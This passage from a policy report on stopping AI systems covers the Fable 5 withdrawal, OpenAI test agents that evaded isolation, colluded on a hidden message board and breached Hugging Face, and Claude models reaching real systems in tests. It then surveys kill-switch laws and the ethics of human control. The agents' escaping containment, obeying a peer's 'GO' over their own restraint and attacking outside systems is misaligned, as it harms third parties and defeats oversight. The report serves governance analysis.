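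The stop was quick and complete, but too broad. It cut off every American user as well as the foreign nationals named in the order. It also cut off the organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence, although the reported bypass concerned the guardrails of Fable 5.

It is harder to judge whether the stop was a false trip. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders cannot weigh its evidence against Anthropic's.

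Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The two models then returned in stages:

- On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June, it lifted the export controls on both models.
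- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The restart therefore depended on a specific repair and on officials' approval of it, though no law had set those conditions.

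The fix made the guardrail stricter for everyone, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably safe, so someone who gets slightly past one should reach only those requests. Anthropic believes the reported bypass went no further than that.

Anthropic could presumably have trained the classifier while Fable 5 was still running, so the benefit of the stop was that nobody could use the bypass in the meantime. The size of that benefit depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since begun drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how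 easily others could find it.

### The victim stops OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some guardrails to see the models' full ability, but it had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and that roughly 700 joined the attack.

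The dates in the table come from a technical report by OpenAI and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test and the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
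| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service that hosts the board offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
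| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public. |

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies compared findings. Hugging Face's monitoring software used a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Neither the detection nor the repairs required knowing whose agents were involved.

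However, a victim can only stop an agent on the victim's own systems. The agents kept running on OpenAI's machines, where only OpenAI could stop them, and by 19 July some had gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Perez anticipated this difficulty in a list of places to halt an agent.

Guardrails hindered part of the response. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' guardrails blocked its urgent, legitimate requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of days. A company that relies on hosted models for emergencies should test beforehand whether guardrails will block its requests.

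### Why OpenAI did not stop them sooner

OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to end the tests at any time. In Perez's terms, a stop was available but unused. Staff who investigated the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the breach, found the message board. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

Part of the trouble was that the leaders who handled the outage in July did not realize that the message board existed or what it meant, although one team had seen it in May. They treated the outage as a conventional security problem and repaired the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed two days after the takedown, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The tests restarted before OpenAI understood what had gone wrong, whereas Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic had dealt with the reason for its withdrawal.

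OpenAI did not run its product guardrails during these tests. In a later experiment, running a model with ChatGPT's program and instructions cut its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently from how they did on 27 June.

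OpenAI now expects staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will probably cause more unnecessary pauses, but pausing a test does little harm compared with letting it attack another company. OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

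Some agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop others from transferring private data, but the agents' own restraint proved unreliable. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no right to give it. An approval provides very little assurance if it comes through a channel the agents can write to, which is one more reason to keep permissions in a separate program.

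The test also gave agents no good way to stop themselves. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and the ones that drove the attack had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning on their tasks. OpenAI now rewards models during training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. A fixed cap on effort would be a simpler guardrail and might have ended many of these runs early, but it would also have limited what the test could measure.

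### Ten days to finish the shutdown

When OpenAI decided to stop the agents, it had no single switch for doing so. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also blocked the test from running and cut the research machines' outside connections.

By 23 July, teams had reported shutting down every job that used the main model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. An operator can stop only the copies it knows about, so it needs a list of where each model is running as well as a way to switch it off.

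OpenAI resumed work gradually. It encrypted the main model, which was an internal prototype, and barred researchers from using it. It also paused one kind of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Other research was slowly restarting under new controls. When its more capable models are tested with tools, their reasoning must now be monitored, a requirement that would have covered the July tests.

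Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to stress its own reforms. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. Hugging Face's disclosure also supports the main point about the stop, because the company published it before anyone had identified the source.

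### Claude models reach real systems and nobody notices

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, and six of them were involved in the three incidents. That is about one in 23,500, so checking a few hundred runs at random would almost certainly have missed them.

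The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Their instructions described a sealed simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately run the models without their cybersecurity guardrails.

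Turning off guardrails is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but preventing harm then depends mostly on isolation. A configuration error removed that protection in Anthropic's tests, and the agents found a way through it in OpenAI's. Neither company had a second control that acted in time. A separate monitor that could pause a run would not have distorted the results of an ordinary test, because it would have needed to act only when a model left the test environment.

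Anthropic learned of the breaches from transcripts after the runs had ended, so it could only notify the affected organisations and correct its procedures. In its first search, it used an AI agent to look for tests with possible internet access, but the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

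Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, according to Forkast, it blamed the test set-up and the way the test was run more than the models. By September it had judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

The two explanations call for different safeguards. Better isolation would solve the problem if the internet connection was its only cause. But on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so faulty isolation was not the cause. An agent that needs the internet for its work requires guardrails on what it does there and someone to monitor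 it while it runs.

The January incident could not have been among the 1,480 that Perez studied. It took place four months before his snapshot of the database, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Such a database omits harms that nobody has noticed, which makes AI safeguards look more effective than they are, and harms that a guardrail prevented, which makes them look less effective.

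## What laws, bills and company policies require

In 506 of the incidents Perez studied, people had the technology to stop an AI system but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use. He therefore looked for that authority in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible, and only three of those apply while the system is running.

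### How to count a stop requirement

A provision counts in the survey if it lets somebody order an interruption of an AI system or service, or requires somebody to carry one out or make one possible. Voluntary commitments and measures against a single user don't count. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI let a provider suspend a user who breaks the law, but the service keeps running for everyone else.

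The rule for what counts as a stop is broad in places. For example, California's AI Transparency Act covers labels on AI-generated content. If a business that licenses a system from a provider alters it so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the business must stop using the system. Perez counts this as a stop, although the requirement is unrelated to danger and other customers can keep using the same system.

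An agent that drives a car or trades shares may face much stricter stop requirements than the survey suggests, because the survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. It misses powers like the one California used to suspend Cruise's driverless service, and presumably also the European rule that trading firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once.

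The forty also include thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots. Counting them as one would reduce the survey to 28 instruments and raise the share with a binding stop from less than a fifth to a quarter. Either way, most of the instruments contain no binding stop. The count covers only stops, so it doesn't show how many instruments require guardrails. The table describes both kinds of control in the seven laws.

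| Law | Guardrails, a stop or both | Who may act | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Both, but the clearest wording on guardrails is not binding | The company using the system and the provider; national authorities can order a recall | Reason to think the system presents a risk or breaks the rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Both: risk controls and withdrawal from the market | The European Commission | Its own judgement that the step is necessary |
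| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A stop | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Risk management, and an order that may amount to a stop | The science minister | An investigation that finds a violation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | A stop | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
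| China, rules of 2023 and 2026 | Both: blocking content or limiting functions, and suspending the service | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, a major security threat, or a refusal to correct a violation |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A stop for one licensee | The provider; public lawyers can sue | Knowledge that the licensee has disabled the labels |

The Chinese row combines two of the seven laws, and the EU AI Act has two rows. The three laws that apply to a system while it is running are the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean law.

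### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes the use of an AI agent to screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the agent so that a person the employer assigns can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act does not define a safe state. If the agent has already rejected half of the applicants, the safe state might mean holding the remaining applications for a person, or it might also require a review of the rejections. According to Perez, no other instrument in the survey specifies the order of steps in a stop. Engineers settle such questions for each machine before anyone uses it, as the stop categories for machinery show.

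Recital 73 of the Act comes closest to describing a guardrail. It calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which would fit a spending limit that an agent cannot change. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but imposes no duty of its own, unlike the article that covers the stop button, which is binding.

Under Article 26(5), the employer must monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent temporarily and inform the provider and the national authority. This trigger is sensible because the employer does not have to prove harm first. But the provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives the employer no independent means of finding a fault. An employer that never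 compares rejected applicants with accepted ones may never find a reason to suspend the agent.

Article 20 separately requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act. Nobody in this chain has to confirm that the agent has stopped running, although a program can report a stop that has not happened, as Joshi found with his own program.

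National authorities can order the provider or the employer to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, but they cannot press the stop button themselves. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. The provider or employer has at most 15 working days to comply, after which the authority must act itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in three days, so a deadline that may suit a faulty product on sale in shops could be too long for AI agents. An authority could set a shorter deadline, but it would first have to learn of the problem and evaluate the system.

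The duties can also pass to a company that is less able to carry them out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the model on its own servers, but it then owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help. Perez notes that the Act ties this help mainly to checks before release and doesn't mention stopping the system.

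### Powers over general-purpose models, and what applies now

The invoice agent in this report's running example would probably not be high-risk, because paying bills is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Act would then not require its owner to have a stop button. The language model inside it could still come under Article 93, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

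Withdrawing a model would stop a dangerous agent, but it would also stop every harmless product built on the same model. The Commission can instead ask a provider to restrict the model's availability, which might limit this damage if the provider can tell its customers apart. In June 2026, Anthropic could not distinguish its customers by nationality.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep a model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The code lists losing the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, so the promise depends on the developer's own testing and honesty.

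Many of the Act's rules on stopping AI systems do not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems, including the stop button and the duty to suspend, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which include having a model withdrawn from the whole EU market, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

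### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korean law gives the government the most direct power to stop a running system. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

The law's weakness is that it does not require anyone to build the shutdown in advance. The science minister may only publish standards for it and recommend that companies follow them, so a company could receive a valid request that it has no quick way to carry out. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because dozens of officials could use it and none has a staff or procedure for doing so. The power also covers only threats to someone's life or body, so it would not apply to an agent that was emptying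 bank accounts.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, relies more on prevention. Companies must manage risks throughout a system's life, and those offering high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. The minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation. The new law mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research on implementing it.

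Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Companies and people who use the system must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can also require a suspension when they consider it necessary, even if the company has not failed in its duties. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he surveyed.

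The law still requires an incident before the state can suspend a system, so an agency that sees danger coming may have to wait. Systems that were already running when the law took effect are a temporary exception. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the state can suspend one that poses a risk of serious harm. After that, suspending these systems also requires an incident.

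Chinese law mostly regulates content. The 2023 rules require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it and to correct the cause, for instance by further training the model. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Rules for human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, come closer to requiring an emergency stop. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and must keep the relevant records.

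Under all of these laws, the authorities have to act on an agent through the company that makes, sells or uses it. None of the laws in the survey covers three of the six places described earlier where an agent can be halted: the servers that run its program, the processors and the power supply. None provides for halting an agent at several places at once, which may be necessary if its program can restart elsewhere.

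### Reporting duties in the United States

The United States has no dedicated law for stopping a running AI system. An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

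State laws mostly require reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer must tell an authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

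Twelve states also regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. Each law requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is a machine and to direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. None requires the chatbot to end the conversation, but California's failed PAUSE Act would have. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, an unusually exact trigger, the operator would have had to silence the chatbot until a human moderator had read the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the operator, so the company would have decided when to restart the chatbot.

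### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It has not become law. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

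The milder measures described earlier, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability, have a weaker status. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring them. They could be used on evidence of a credible risk, whereas the Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
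- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second kind has a very high threshold. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a similar malfunction would have to run for about ten minutes to qualify, and officials would need longer to establish that it had. The fourth is easier to meet because it requires no harm. A coding agent that deleted a colleague's files to make room for its own work might qualify. The effect would depend largely on how officials used this discretion, although any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

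The company would have to carry out the Secretary's order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. No other American proposal would require a company to preserve the model and its records. The EU Act is weaker on verification because it doesn't require anyone to confirm that a stop has worked.

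A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A mistaken order could keep a widely used system offline for a week before anyone outside the department reviewed it.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would ruin a company at the bill's revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine for some time if it thought the order was wrong. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

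The bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the proposal to that incident, but the sponsor's published draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had disclosed its role in the breach. The bill's definitions of all four kinds of incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It is also unclear whether an internal prototype that no customer can use would count as covered technology.

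DW adds that even a successful bill would rely on private companies to cooperate. The Perez study points out that the bill covers neither the processors nor the power supply and does not say in what order to apply its measures. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a system, so officials and the company would have to settle them case by case, as they did for Anthropic's two models.

### Other proposals in Congress

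Senators have also proposed kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill S. 5417 among recent proposals to require a means of rapidly interrupting AI systems. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate in September 2026 to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The request failed, but this is little indication of how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote.

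Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a different approach that Senate negotiators were drafting the same month. The draft bill would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking a release can prevent harm, but only if the danger shows up in testing. It would not stop an agent that goes wrong months later unless the government could also withdraw a model after its release.

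*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who would act, since it names the Secretary, but it is less clear about the other two points because its four triggers vary so widely.

### California's veto and its return to the idea

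California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when the legislature passed S.B. 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown.

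The bill's shutdown requirement included training, so it would have applied to a model that no customer had yet used. The developer would have decided when to shut a model down, under conditions it had written itself, and the bill gave the state no power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

S.B. 1047 was also the first proposal to cover harm caused by the shutdown itself. A developer would have had to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". For example, if a hospital or power company relied on the model, the developer might have had to arrange a fallback first. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar clause, but it applies to the Secretary when writing the rules.

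Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes him as saying that regulation needs to be based on "empirical evidence and science" and that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. These objections concern the bill's breadth and leave open whether a narrower shutdown rule would be sound.

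On 18 September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several tests, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The order did not give anyone the power to stop an AI system. The agencies had until 16 November to propose how to require a kill switch, outside evaluations, and reports of a wider range of incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers and describes a proposal, also under consideration, to place independent assessors inside AI companies.

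The recommendations, released on 18 November, combine the two kinds of control more fully than the federal bill. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

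Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. This initially leaves the decision to the people who know the system best, but it could delay a shutdown because officials would have to ask the company and be refused before acting. Developers would have to demonstrate, not just state, that they can shut a model down.

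The state would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would help only if companies recognised incidents. OpenAI's staff did not treat their agents' message board as an emergency when they found it, so the new deadline might have made no difference in that case.

Better outside evidence could help with that. Under the recommendations, independent auditors would be licensed, and the state would consider assigning them to companies, which currently hire their own. An employee of METR, which audits AI developers, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. An auditor the company cannot replace should find it easier to report a failed shutdown test.

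None of this was law in early December 2026. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

| Proposal | Guardrails, a stop or both | Who could order a stop | On what evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly a stop, with milder measures to consider | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Before the House |
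| California's S.B. 1047 | Both: a safety plan and a full shutdown | The developer | Conditions in its own safety plan | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Both: safety standards and a shutdown | The developer first, then the state | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | No bill yet |
| California's PAUSE Act | A pause in one conversation | The operator | Two credible crisis expressions in 72 hours | Failed |

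### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Its reason, quoted in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), was that without American restraint, Britain would be overrun by superintelligent systems "created in the US", since a switch in one country cannot control a model that runs in another.

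That is a fair objection to relying on a national switch for protection against the most powerful foreign systems, but a much weaker one to stop requirements in general. Britain could still require hospitals and banks to be able to disconnect an agent from their own records, wherever the model runs. Hugging Face stopped an attack on its systems without controlling the machines the attacking agents were running on. According to Perez, Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

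### What companies promise

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. These frameworks are voluntary and mostly cover whether to develop or release a model. Perez compared frameworks and found none that commits its developer to being able to interrupt a model already in use.

- **Anthropic's** policy commits it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of three scenarios, which depend on what its competitors are doing.
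- **Google DeepMind's** framework relies on guardrails against misuse. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company withholds the model, a decision it makes before release.
- **OpenAI's** framework commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. Against a misaligned model, it relies on isolation and restricted permissions.

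In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work that did not meet stronger security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development otherwise continued. This partial stop with tighter guardrails may have been reasonable, but it was much less than a halt.

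OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for severe security alerts, described earlier, is more concrete because it specifies who acts, on what evidence and by when. Few of the laws in this section do that. But OpenAI set the rule for itself and can change it.

The frameworks also depend on evidence that the developer produces. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that future AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and also be good at deception, so it demands very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that a high standard offers little protection against a system that can obscure the evidence. This seems right unless someone else can check the raw records.

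Microsoft's written policies go further. Its 2022 Responsible AI Standard required developers to describe how to turn features off and how long this would take to reach every user, but did not require them to build a way to turn them off. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal, a technology magazine, describes as putting human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even a final version would only state how a model should behave, and in tests, other models have not always followed such instructions.

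Companies that buy agents may have trouble finding out whether they can stop them. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, catalogued what the developers of 30 agents disclose. It found several agents that act on their own and have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. These products may have stop controls that their developers haven't described, but an undocumented control is little help to a user who needs to stop one agent quickly and doesn't know the control exists.

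### Weapons

Military rules combine guardrails and shutdown mechanisms more explicitly. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Designers must make a weapon complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request input from its operator before continuing. The military must also be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

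The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and it binds only one country's forces. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *The Science Diplomat* reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

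## Ethical arguments about restraint, stopping and who decides

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control". This phrase was about as vague as the US directive's "appropriate" judgement until philosophers tried to define it. The definition also matters for ordinary AI agents, because a company can install a spending limit and a stop button without anyone being in control of the agent.

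### What meaningful human control requires

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions, and a system must meet both.

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

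Tracking requires more than good results. One image program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The invoice agent's limit of €20,000 a day has a similar fault. The company set the limit to reduce losses from fraud, but the program responds only to the total. In the earlier example, it let four fraudulent payments through and then held up a genuine bill. The limit was still worth having because it capped the loss, but it doesn't make the agent responsive to the company's reasons.

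A stop can be used for far more reasons than a guardrail, because a person decides when to use it. That advantage disappears if the person knows too little to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of someone whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. An accountant who halts the agent at every alert without seeing the invoices is in much the same position.

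Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody in this case has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The same could happen if the invoice agent's supplier knew that the agent matched invoices by name alone, while the accountant believed that it also checked the bank account. Explaining how the matching works might give her the understanding she lacks, which a stop button would not do.

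Scholars disagree about whether control requires a person to decide on each action as it happens. For weapons, Peter Asaro argues that an operator must approve every attack shortly beforehand, while Mark Roorda thinks careful planning before launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's general point but doubt that commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough for current planning procedures to provide control. John McDermid of the University of York argues that when people cannot realistically override a civilian system, they exercise control by deciding whether to let it operate at all. A guardrail that someone set last month can therefore be a form of human control today, provided that the person understood the agent and remains accountable for it.

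Control of this kind does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why he is to blame. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues for a stricter view, on which a system should respond to the considerations that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge (explained in Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*). On that view, an agent that helped its owner cheat suppliers would not be under meaningful control, but somebody would still have to judge which considerations count.

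### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the system's reputation while harming the operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and its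 designers had left the operators without the reading they needed.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how hard it can be to take over from a machine in an emergency. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, but it was so high that the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so lowering it seemed to be a mistake. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

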